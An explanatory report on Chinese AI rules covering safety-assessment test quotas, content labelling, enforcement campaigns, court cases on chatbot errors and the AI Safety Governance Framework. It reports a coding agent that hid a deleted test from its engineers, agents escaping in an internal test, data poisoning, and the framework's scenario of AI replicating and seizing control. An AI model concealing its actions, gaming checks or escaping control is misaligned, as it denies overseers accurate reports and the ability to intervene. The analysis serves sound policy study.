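Political content is in the first group and applies to every service. Inaccurate and unreliable content make up the last group, which applies only to services with "higher safety requirements". The 2025 standard lists critical information infrastructure, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling and financial information as examples. Even for these services, content is "inaccurate" only if it grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception. "Unreliable" content has no gross errors but does not help the user.

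The museum's wrong closing time doesn't lower the pass rate, because a museum guide is not one of these services and a wrong hour doesn't contradict science or mainstream opinion. The burst dam example counts whatever the service, because false and harmful information is in the first group.

The final standard includes financial information services among its examples, which TC260's 2024 annex did not. An assessor could now argue that the savings app's reply, which describes a fund's steady growth but omits its frozen withdrawals, is unreliable because it fails to help the customer. This comes closer to a rule against misleading people than anything else in the annex. But the test is whether the answer helped, and an assessor might decide that a true account of ten years' growth was of some help.

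It is less clear how the standard applies when somebody asks a general chatbot about a drug dose, as many people would. The annex refers to the use of generative AI "for specific service types". A strict assessor could say that the chatbot provides medical information whenever it answers such a question, while a lenient one could say that its provider never offered a medical service. The standard does not settle which reading is correct.

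The quotas also favour political content. The smallest permitted bank has 2,000 questions, of which at least 400 must cover the first group but only 40 must cover inaccuracy and unreliability together. Providers need no keywords for these two risks and no questions about them that the model must refuse. Part of the difference makes sense, because keywords can catch banned slogans but not wrong dates. That doesn't explain why a medical chatbot should need only 20 questions designed to find inaccurate answers.

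The main text has a separate clause on accuracy, which the drafters weakened. The 2023 draft prohibited erroneous content. Since February 2024 the clause has instead required "technical measures" to make answers fit the user's intent better, bring them closer to scientific knowledge and mainstream perception, and reduce errors. An assessor looks for a written accuracy requirement in the provider's internal rules and suitable measures in its technical plan, but nobody has to measure whether errors have decreased.

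The standard therefore supports the lenient reading of "effective" in Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures. It also requires providers to tell users about the service's limitations, on the home page or in the service agreement. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would presumably satisfy that requirement, but the savings app's customer would not have learned about the frozen withdrawals from it.

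### A worked example

Suppose a provider draws 1,000 questions from its bank, and reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 83 of the model's answers. The calculation is

(1,000 − 83) ÷ 1,000 = 91.7%

so the model passes this check. It could have given 17 more bad answers, because 100 failures make exactly 90%, and the standard asks for "not less than 90 percent". The software check is separate. If it finds 104 bad answers in its own sample of 1,000, the rate is 89.6%, and the provider fails the clause even though its model passed by hand.

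The figure of 91.7% doesn't show which questions the model failed. The standard sets a single pass mark for all 31 risks together. In the smallest permitted question bank, 50 questions might concern the promotion of terrorism. If its other answers were acceptable, a model could fail all 50 and still score at least 95%, or fail all 20 questions on inaccuracy and score at least 98%.

The figure also doesn't measure how serious the failures were, because a stereotype about old people and a lethal drug dose from a medical chatbot each lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

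A test of this size usually misses rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 replies, the probability that 1,000 replies contain no such answer is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. At a million replies a day, the same model would give users about a hundred dangerous answers daily. Even a perfect score on 1,000 independent questions would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 0.3%.

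Chance also affects results near the pass mark. If a model would fail 220 of the 2,000 questions in a bank, its true pass rate is 89%, and it should fail the check. But about 9% of the time, a random half of the bank will contain 100 or fewer of those questions, and the model will pass. The standard does not forbid a provider from drawing a second sample if the model fails on the first.

A bigger weakness is that the provider writes the questions, so it can write easy ones or train its model on them. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and does not require the provider to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A high score may then show only that the model has learned the answers to those questions. The CAC's own questioning of models is the obvious remedy, if it works as the press reports describe.

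A model that just meets the 90% mark should still give users far fewer bad answers than one in ten. The test questions are about risky subjects, so the model will probably fail a larger share of them than of the everyday questions people ask. The mark also applies to the model's raw output, before keyword filters and other safeguards have removed anything.

Passing the test doesn't exempt a provider from the ban on illegal content in Article 4(1) of the Interim Measures, which makes no allowance for a 10% failure rate. A provider that scores 91.7% may have documented dozens of answers that would break the law if its service gave them to the public.

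### The 2024 warning about AI that deceives people

One sentence in the technical document of February 2024 went well beyond content. In it, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

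The warning was in the document's fourth chapter, on general provisions, but the safety assessment covered only chapters five to eight, so no test accompanied it. None of the 31 risks concerned a model that deceives people or copies itself. A provider could therefore ignore the warning and still report that it fully met the requirements. A provider that wanted to follow it would have had little guidance, because the document did not explain how to recognise such a model or what "caution" would involve.

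The warning is absent from the October 2023 draft. It was gone again by May 2024, when the State Administration for Market Regulation published its consultation draft, and it isn't in the final standard. Neither of the later texts explains the omission. The drafters may have thought that a standard meant for testing shouldn't include a sentence nobody could test, or that the subject needed its own document. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which deals with loss of control, in September 2024.

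The new checks for backdoors are the closest thing in the 2025 standard to a test for hidden behaviour. Attackers usually plant backdoors, so these checks defend against sabotage. They would not have caught the coding agent that hid a deleted test from its engineers, because the agent needed no secret trigger and its report contained none of the 31 risks.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems and do less to prevent catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or escaping human control. Developers would also have to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a given level of ability.

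The refusal test records whether a model declined a question connected with terrorism. It does not measure how much the model could help a terrorist who got around its safeguards. The researchers are therefore too hopeful when they read the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set limits based on what models can do.

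## Enforcement: labels, clean-up campaigns and the first ruling on AI errors

The tests in the national standard take place before a service opens. Once false content circulates, Chinese authorities act mainly against the people who fabricate it and against providers that lack a filing, adequate filters or labels. A provider faces less legal risk when its chatbot merely gets something wrong. In the first Chinese case about such an error, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in late 2025 that the provider had taken reasonable care and owed the user nothing.

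### Labels show where content came from

The CAC and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and set out two kinds of label. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken announcement in a recording. An embedded label is part of the metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file. It marks the content as AI-generated, identifies the provider whose service made it and includes a reference number.

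Providers must embed a label in every AI-generated file and add a visible one where the content could confuse the public, as with cloned voices, generated faces and chatbots that write like a person. Many files therefore need both, although Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes the requirement as "visible or embedded identifiers". A mandatory national standard sets the details. On a picture, for example, the lettering must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side.

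Users who post AI-generated content must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function. A user may ask the provider for a copy without a visible label, and the provider may supply one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or provide tools for doing so.

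Platforms that carry the content have to check each file and tell the public what they find:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell the public |
|---|---|
| An embedded label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No embedded label, but the user declares the content as AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

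A screenshot or a conversion to another format can remove the metadata, and then the platform depends on the user's honesty or on its own detection software.

A label shows that content was made with AI, not whether it is true. If the prankster properly labelled a video of the dam bursting, the video would still be false. An accurate AI translation of a real flood warning carries the same label as the hoax, while a false report written without AI carries none. The label gives viewers a reason to check the content, but they have to do so themselves.

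Labels do guard against one form of deception, passing off a synthetic face or voice as real. A visible label is required when content could confuse people, and this test is closer to a conduct-based rule than the accuracy duty in the Interim Measures is. But the test concerns confusion about who or what made the content, so the savings app could label its reply as AI-generated and still leave out the frozen withdrawals.

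### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

The CAC enforces many of its content rules through periodic campaigns called Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). On 30 April 2026 it launched a four-month campaign on AI. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) describes a first phase on governance "at the source", meaning providers and their models. The second phase dealt with how people used the output.

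The figures come from two notices by the Cyberspace Administration of China, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) on the first phase and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) on the second.

| | First phase (notice of 6 July) | Second phase (notice of 2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Missing filings, weak safety filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
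| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Products dealt with | Over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | Over 2,400 websites, apps and similar services |

The campaign total must be higher than the 5.61 million that press reports often give, because the CAC had already counted more than 6 million items in July. If no item was counted in both phases, the total is above 11.6 million. Neither notice breaks the number down, so nobody outside the CAC can tell how many items were false and how many were violent, vulgar or unlabelled.

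The second notice gives seven groups of example cases, with the account names partly masked. Accounts in one group used AI to fake disaster scenes and rescues, invent news and create digital presenters who sold goods with false claims. The CAC accused them of misleading elderly people and causing panic. Accounts in other groups impersonated public figures with swapped faces and voices, or posted violent images and disturbing cartoons involving children. Another group rewrote classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with invented, sensational plots. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that officials call such material "digital swill". Few people would take it for fact, so the campaign includes it mostly for reasons other than accuracy.

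Six of the seven groups concern people who ran accounts. The CAC reports only that it or the platforms dealt with them "according to law and agreement" (the agreement being the platform's terms of use). It does not disclose how many accounts were permanently closed. The seventh group consists of AI products whose agents had sexual or otherwise harmful material in their cover pictures, profiles and conversations. For products whose operators refused to correct the problem, the notice lists warnings, fines of unspecified amounts, removal from app stores and closure.

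None of these cases involved a chatbot giving someone a wrong answer. The first phase targeted providers, but a provider could break most of the rules enforced in that phase without publishing anything false, for instance by failing to file its model.

The exception is data poisoning, which means planting false or harmful material where a model will learn from it or look it up, so that the model repeats it to users. Whoever plants the material intends the falsehood, and the provider fails by letting it in. According to the first notice, DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies during data collection and preparation. Officials in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, had companies run frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to catch faults that have come back. Both measures could reduce wrong answers, although the CAC presents them as protection against manipulation.

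Douyin, Kuaishou and other platforms expanded their libraries of faces, voiceprints and known violations. These help to identify a cloned celebrity but would not help a moderator check a report that a dam has burst.

Neither notice mentions a penalty for inaccuracy alone. Local officials may still raise inaccuracy with companies in private, and the notices describe summonses and on-site supervision. But a provider reading the notices for guidance would conclude that it should attend to its filing, filters and labels first.

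Under the Interim Measures, regulators impose penalties set out in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its new Article 20, which covers AI, the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translation by Cowhig, 2026, in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*). The consultancy Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, regards Article 20 as a policy signal that creates no binding duties for developers.

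The changes to the penalties have more practical effect. The maximum fine for a company that fails to remove banned information posted by its users used to be 500,000 yuan, and is now 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million) in the most serious cases. A video platform that leaves the dam hoax online could now be fined far more. The increase makes little difference for the museum's chatbot, because no law bans giving a wrong closing time.

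### What a person must know or intend

Whether Chinese law punishes a person for spreading false information depends partly on what that person knew. Criminal law has the strictest knowledge requirement. Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law covers anyone who invents a false report of a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spreads it online, or who spreads such a report knowing it is false. The report must also seriously disrupt public order. The sentence is up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the consequences are serious. The prankster who had a chatbot write the dam report could fall under this article, but a neighbour who believed the report and passed it on would not.

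For less serious cases, the police can act under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. The version in force since 1 January 2026 punishes people who "deliberately" spread rumours or raise false alarms with five to ten days' detention and a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan, with lighter penalties in minor cases. The older text did not apply that word directly to spreading rumours, which made it easier to argue that people could be punished for an honest mistake.

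In civil cases, carelessness is enough to make a publisher liable. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026) describes a user who asked an AI tool for a video script about the death of a livestreamer. The tool drew on several online articles, and the user recorded the script unchanged. The video claimed that the streamer's team had pressed him to keep broadcasting after a doctor told him to rest. The streamer's agency sued. The user argued that AI had written the text from published reports, but the court held that anyone who publishes AI output must first make the necessary checks. The user had to apologise and pay some compensation.

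A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district ruled similarly against a blogger whose AI-written article presented an unrelated company as an important subsidiary of a well-known one. According to a Workers' Daily article reprinted as CFi.CN's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), the blogger knew that the text came from AI and might be untrue, but neither checked it nor labelled it clearly. The court ordered a public correction and 30,000 yuan in damages. A similar finding would not by itself support a conviction under the second half of Article 291-1, because knowing that AI output *might* be false is very different from knowing that it *is* false.

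Companies can also be liable for a tool designed for fakery. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports on two companies involved in a service that generated recommendation posts for a social media platform. The court found that they had breached their duty of care in both how the tool worked and what it was for, and ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan. The ruling was on unfair competition and protected the platform's stock of authentic posts. Because the court judged the service's purpose, it did not need to find an error in any particular post.

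### The university campus that did not exist

The Hangzhou case began on 29 June 2025, when a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the campus did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it did and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. After he showed it the admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue for compensation at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The fullest account is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper.

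The user sued the company for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him, made him miss a chance to apply and forced him to spend money checking it. He also argued that the chatbot had promised to pay. The company replied that a model's output was not a promise by the company, that it had taken proper care and that he had suffered no loss.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the court's announcement to 29 December 2025. Many reports followed in January, so some accounts give that month for the ruling. The judgment was still not public in February, so published descriptions of the reasoning rely on summaries.

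The court dealt with the promise first. Under Chinese law, an AI system is not a person and can't make a binding declaration. The company had also not used the chatbot to convey an offer of its own, and the court thought an ordinary user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise of this kind.

The judges then had to choose a standard of liability. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning liable even if it was not careless. The court instead classified the chatbot as a service and applied the general rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which requires the injured person to show fault. It reasoned that a chatbot has no single defined use against which to inspect its quality, that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider has limited ability to foresee or control them. It also feared that strict liability would hold back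 the industry.

The type of loss also mattered. Liang complained of a missed opportunity and extra costs, which lawyers call pure economic loss. He had not suffered injury to his body, property or reputation. The court therefore did not treat the harm itself as a sign of wrongdoing and looked for a breach of duty.

### What the provider had to do

The court divided the provider's duty of care into three parts. The provider has a strict duty of review for toxic, harmful or other content that the law bans. It must also warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and it must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate.

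Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in the Zhejiang newspaper that the duty on illegal content is a duty of result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates such content. The duty on accuracy, he wrote, covers only the means the provider uses. His reading of the first duty matches the words "must not generate" in the Interim Measures but goes a little further than the summaries of the judgment, which mention strict review but not automatic fault.

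The ruling leaves less doubt about accuracy, where it confirms that providers have a duty of effort. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers report that the court relied on the accuracy clause in Article 4(5) and found that Chinese law does not require providers to ensure that every answer is correct. The court considered a full check of all output to be beyond current technology.

The company met this duty with fairly ordinary measures. It had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had completed the required filing and safety assessment. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

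According to CTILS, the court would expect more of providers in two situations. When a user asks a professional question that affects personal safety or property, the provider must give a prominent warning at the appropriate moment. Services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings so they can prove what they did.

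This is a lenient version of a duty of effort. The published accounts do not mention an error rate or any test of whether the company's measures worked. Retrieval is supposed to base answers on documents, yet this chatbot kept saying that a nonexistent campus was real until the user showed it the university's own page. The court apparently accepted that the company used a recognised technique without asking why it had failed here. Comparing the company with the industry average is also a weak test, because a common practice can still be inadequate.

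Such a warning would help the savings app's customer as little as the general notice that the national standard requires, because a warning about inaccuracy doesn't show what an accurate reply left out.

The ruling is also a weaker precedent than headlines suggested. Decisions like this one do not bind other Chinese courts. The plaintiff would have lost even if the company had been careless, because he had no evidence of loss and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about applying. The case was also a civil claim, so the CAC could still order a provider to correct a persistently unreliable service without any user having to prove harm.

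The head of the court's cross-border trade division defended the fault standard in the same newspaper, arguing that strict liability at this early stage could discourage innovation. He or she also urged the public to treat chatbots as aids and check their answers. The advice is sensible, but it leaves users to bear the harm from errors they miss. Chinese legal scholars quoted in Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) argued that people should not simply be asked to tolerate errors, and that the law must provide a remedy when AI does real and serious harm.

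### When the error is about a person

The scholars were discussing a case that had the opposite outcome. In September 2024 a Nanjing lawyer, Li Xiaoliang, searched for his own name on Baidu. Its "AI smart answer" displayed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe and the false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. He sent a legal letter and complained repeatedly, but the claim never disappeared completely. Baidu argued in court that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an immature technology.

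Courts at both levels rejected that defence and found Baidu at fault for defamation. They ordered a written apology but refused Li's claim for damages, because the technology was young and Baidu had taken steps to repair the harm.

Both courts based their decisions on fault, so the Nanjing ruling does not restore a duty to guarantee accuracy. Fault was easier to find in the Nanjing case because an invented criminal record directly damages a reputation and is a type of error that a provider can anticipate. Baidu's system also displayed the answer publicly in search results, while the Hangzhou chatbot was replying to one user. According to CFi.CN, the Nanjing court treated Baidu as the producer and publisher of the answer, with a higher duty to review it. A provider could reasonably respond by checking answers that link a named person to a crime much more carefully than answers about campuses.

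In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for all courts, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Article 3 adopts the fault standard wherever no statute provides otherwise. Article 7 covers AI output that violates rights such as reputation and privacy. A provider is liable if it fails to act in time after the injured person notifies it with initial evidence and proof of identity. Users who maliciously prompt a system into producing such content are liable themselves.

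As worded, Article 7 could let a provider escape liability for the first defamatory answer if it fixed the problem quickly after a complaint, but the court's adjudication committee did not want companies to rely on that. According to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026), courts may also apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service jointly liable if it did nothing when it knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights.

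Article 7 does not cover a wrong closing time or an imaginary campus, since neither violates anyone's reputation or privacy. Those errors fall under the general fault test in Article 3, under which judges consider the possible harm, the precautions a company took and what was technically possible. The measures that satisfied the Hangzhou court in 2025 may therefore not be enough in a later case, once better ones are in common use.

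## Loss of control and misuse in the AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's main text on AI systems that escape human control. It also covers misuse, such as using AI to build weapons or attack networks. TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Version 2.0 has sharper warnings and sorts risks into five grades. But the Framework is only guidance, so no grade creates a legal duty, and most of its measures against loss of control are vague.

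### Who wrote it, and how guidance can become a standard

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both during China's annual cybersecurity awareness week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the CAC's announcement of version 2.0. The national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. The acknowledgements name Alibaba and Huawei.

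The CAC calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260, which makes it voluntary guidance.

Although the framework is voluntary, it can influence later binding rules. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Both frameworks are voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

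Sheehan and Singer also cite the labelling standards as an early result of the Framework. The Framework may have helped advance the labelling rules, but it did not start them. The voluntary labelling guideline came out a year before the Framework, and the draft mandatory standard appeared in the same month as version 1.0.

### Version 1.0: where falsehood, misuse and escape appear

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 13 "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself (models, data and computer systems), and 13 "application" risks, which come from its use. It divides the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. False content appears in both groups, while misuse and loss of control are application risks.

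| Subject | Place in the list | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Inherent: models | A model presents untrue or unreasonable content as fact |
| Bad training data | Inherent: data | False or poisoned material makes a model less accurate |
| False information | Application: cyberspace | Generated content spreads falsehoods and threatens lives, property and "ideological security" |
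| Unlabelled AI content | Application: cyberspace | Users can't tell whether they are dealing with AI or where content came from |
| Cyberattacks | Application: cyberspace | Attackers use AI to find weaknesses, write malicious code and send phishing emails |
| Crime | Application: real world | AI teaches criminal techniques or helps to hide illegal acts |
| Weapons | Application: real world | Non-experts find it much easier to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
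| "Cognitive warfare" | Application: cognitive | Fake news and videos interfere in another country's affairs |
| Loss of control | Application: ethical | AI gathers resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people |

The museum chatbot's wrong closing time counts as a hallucination, and the prankster's fake dam burst counts as false information. The savings app is harder to place. One of the cyberspace risks has "misleading users" in its title, but it concerns confusion about whether AI made something, and the app's customer was not confused about that.

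Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks. TC260's English text describes a future AI that acquires outside resources by itself, replicates, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and attempts "to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the last step more mildly, as competing with humans for control. According to Reuters, this was the first time China had included an explicit scenario of this kind in such a framework.

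The passage mentions self-awareness alongside behaviors that an engineer can test, such as self-replication. A laboratory can give a model access to a closed network and see whether it copies itself, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. A model also wouldn't need to be self-aware to replicate or take over other computers, so a developer who waited for signs of self-awareness could miss the more practical danger.

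TC260 warned in February 2024 that AI might deceive humans or copy itself. The scenario in version 1.0 includes copying but not deception, although a system that hid its actions would carry out every other step more easily. The coding agent that deleted a failing test without disclosing it therefore fits none of the 26 risks well. The closest is poor explainability, which covers outputs that engineers cannot predict or trace.

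Among the real-world risks, "loss of control" has a more ordinary meaning. It describes a system, such as a self-driving car or a diagnostic tool, that fails because of improper use or an attack.

### What TC260 changed in version 2.0

The preface to version 2.0 attributes the update to breakthroughs that were "beyond expectation". Jiang (2025) mentions two in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run China Daily. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had become much more capable. Developers had also released small, efficient models that anyone could download, which let many more people run their own AI systems.

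TC260 added a third category, "derivative" risks, for the effects of AI on society as a whole. These include lost jobs, heavy use of electricity and water, emotional dependence on chatbots and damage to people's ability to learn for themselves. The loss-of-control scenario now belongs to this category. (Geopolitechs says version 1.0 already had all three categories, but its text has only two.)

The scenario now begins with a sudden "leap" in intelligence that exceeds expectations. As before, AI might then acquire resources, replicate, become self-aware and seek power. If abilities grow steadily, developers can watch each model and tighten their safeguards as they go. But a sudden leap would give them little warning, so the safeguards would have to be in place already.

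TC260 added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governance principles. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for a control system at "critical stages" so that people keep the final decision. The appendix also requires AI to be aligned with human values.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so it is good evidence of how the regulator wants people to understand the document, but hardly an independent assessment.

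**Weapons.** Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Despite the wording, this is a risk of misuse, because the AI does what its user asks and people lose control only of the knowledge. TC260 explains that a terrorist might get this knowledge from a model that learned the basics from its training data, or from one connected to software that retrieves documents.

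Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. But version 1.0 had already warned that AI could help non-experts make such weapons, and version 2.0 mainly adds an explanation of how.

**Open models.** Chinese companies have released many models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make a model work, then run or change it. Version 2.0 warns that a defect in an open model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Version 1.0 had included the first warning, but for any reused model. According to Sheehan and Singer, the government had generally supported open weights, and version 2.0 is the first authoritative Chinese discussion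 of their risks.

However, safeguards that stop attackers can also hinder defenders, and regulators have to weigh both effects. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents. More tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

### Five grades, none of which triggers a duty

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems. Version 2.0 adds a method for grading their risks, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* summarises. An assessor considers three factors: the application scenario (what the system is for), its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The result is one of five grades:

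1. Low risk
2. Moderate risk
3. Considerable risk
4. Major risk
5. Extremely serious risk

No grade triggers a legal duty, because TC260 cannot impose one through guidance. SESEC expects the grades to allow "more targeted safety measures", but does not link any grade to a particular measure, such as an outside test or a ban on release. Sheehan and Singer find the system rather abstract and "a bit bureaucratic". The drafters want sector regulators to adapt it. A banking regulator could, for example, issue its own rule requiring a human to approve every loan decision by a "major risk" system.

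Another Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, attaches consequences to its grades. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or public release. This framework is also voluntary, but a company that adopted it would at least know what to do when a test went badly.

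The three factors could also miss the risk from a powerful unreleased model, which has no public use and almost no users and so could look safe on two of them. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026, for example, were taking part in an internal test. A grading standard could solve this problem by putting a system in the top grades for a high level of intelligence alone.

In version 1.0, TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", which it never specified, and requiring protection for them from design to maintenance. As written, the recommendation could cover an unreleased model, which the filing rules in the Interim Measures do not.

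### How specific are the countermeasures?

Both versions pair risks with technical measures. The table lists the main measures for loss of control and misuse, with an assessment of how much direction each gives developers.

| Danger | Countermeasure | Version | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Emergency management and control measures" for systems in key sectors | 1.0 | Very vague; doesn't describe the measures |
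| Loss of control | Human control at critical stages | 2.0 | Vague; leaves the choice of stages to others |
| Loss of control | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations | 2.0 | Names a mechanism, but no trigger or test |
| Weapons | Keep sensitive data on weapons out of training | 1.0 and 2.0 | Fairly specific, but without a pass mark |
| Weapons | Trace how people use AI systems | 1.0 | Vague; sets a goal without a method |
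| Abuse in general | Limit services to their intended setting and remove features open to abuse | 1.0 | Usable for a narrow product, less so for a general chatbot |
| Abuse of open models | Strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread | 2.0 | Very vague |

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed little to address the loss-of-control scenario it had described. The section on ethical risks has two measures. The first is about discrimination, and the second calls for emergency controls in government departments, critical infrastructure and systems that affect public safety or health. The second measure would require a hospital to be able to stop its diagnostic system, but it would not apply to a laboratory training a model that might copy itself.

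The circuit breakers in version 2.0 are an improvement because developers are required to build them. Developers must still work out what counts as an "extreme situation", who may trigger the circuit breakers and how to check that they work. If a model had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, a circuit breaker on the developer's machines might not stop the copies.

For that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest more concretely that companies renting out computing power could monitor their machines for signs of an AI replicating and cut off its access to hardware.

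A switch also doesn't help if nobody sees a reason to use it. The coding agent's engineers had the final decision on its work, as the appendix to version 2.0 requires, but the agent's report gave them no reason to step in.

Some of version 2.0's less dramatic advice would have helped more. Geopolitechs counts over 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, including a way to return to an earlier version during development, checks on other companies' tools before deployment, and logs during operation. A log of the coding agent's actions would have recorded the deletion, though it would have been useful only if somebody read it.

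Filtering the training data, the main measure against weapons misuse, has two weaknesses. It does not address the second of the two routes TC260 describes, because retrieval software fetches documents after training. TC260 also does not define "sensitive data". A developer can safely remove instructions for making nerve gas, but doctors and safety inspectors also need much of the basic knowledge in biology and chemistry. The national standard for generative AI services is far more exact about forbidden content in training data, with set sample sizes and pass marks.

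Sheehan and Singer call the measures on open models "unsatisfying". An assessment of how flaws spread might reveal an accidental defect before thousands of developers copied it, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a sound model and training it to ignore its safeguards. The original developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, so most of the useful work has to happen before release. For instance, developers could test how easy the safeguards are to remove.

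### The emergency response guidelines

TC260 issued its *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) on the same day as version 2.0. This separate guidance covers what companies that provide generative AI services should do when something goes wrong. TC260 had published a draft in December 2024, and the final text became public on 22 September 2025, a week after its official date.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. The severity criteria include the importance of the affected services and data and the size of the business losses. The December draft had four severity levels, which Digital Policy Alert translates as general, moderate, severe and particularly severe.

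The response follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, which also governs natural disasters and epidemics. Suppose an attacker tampers with a chatbot so that it tells users the dam above their town has burst. In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, the provider should already have written a plan and chosen a response team. In the second phase, monitoring and early warning, software checks prompts and answers in real time and detects the false alarms.

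In the third phase, response and rescue, the team assesses how serious the incident is, activates the plan and acts at once to limit the harm. In the last phase, recovery and reconstruction, the provider reviews how well it responded.

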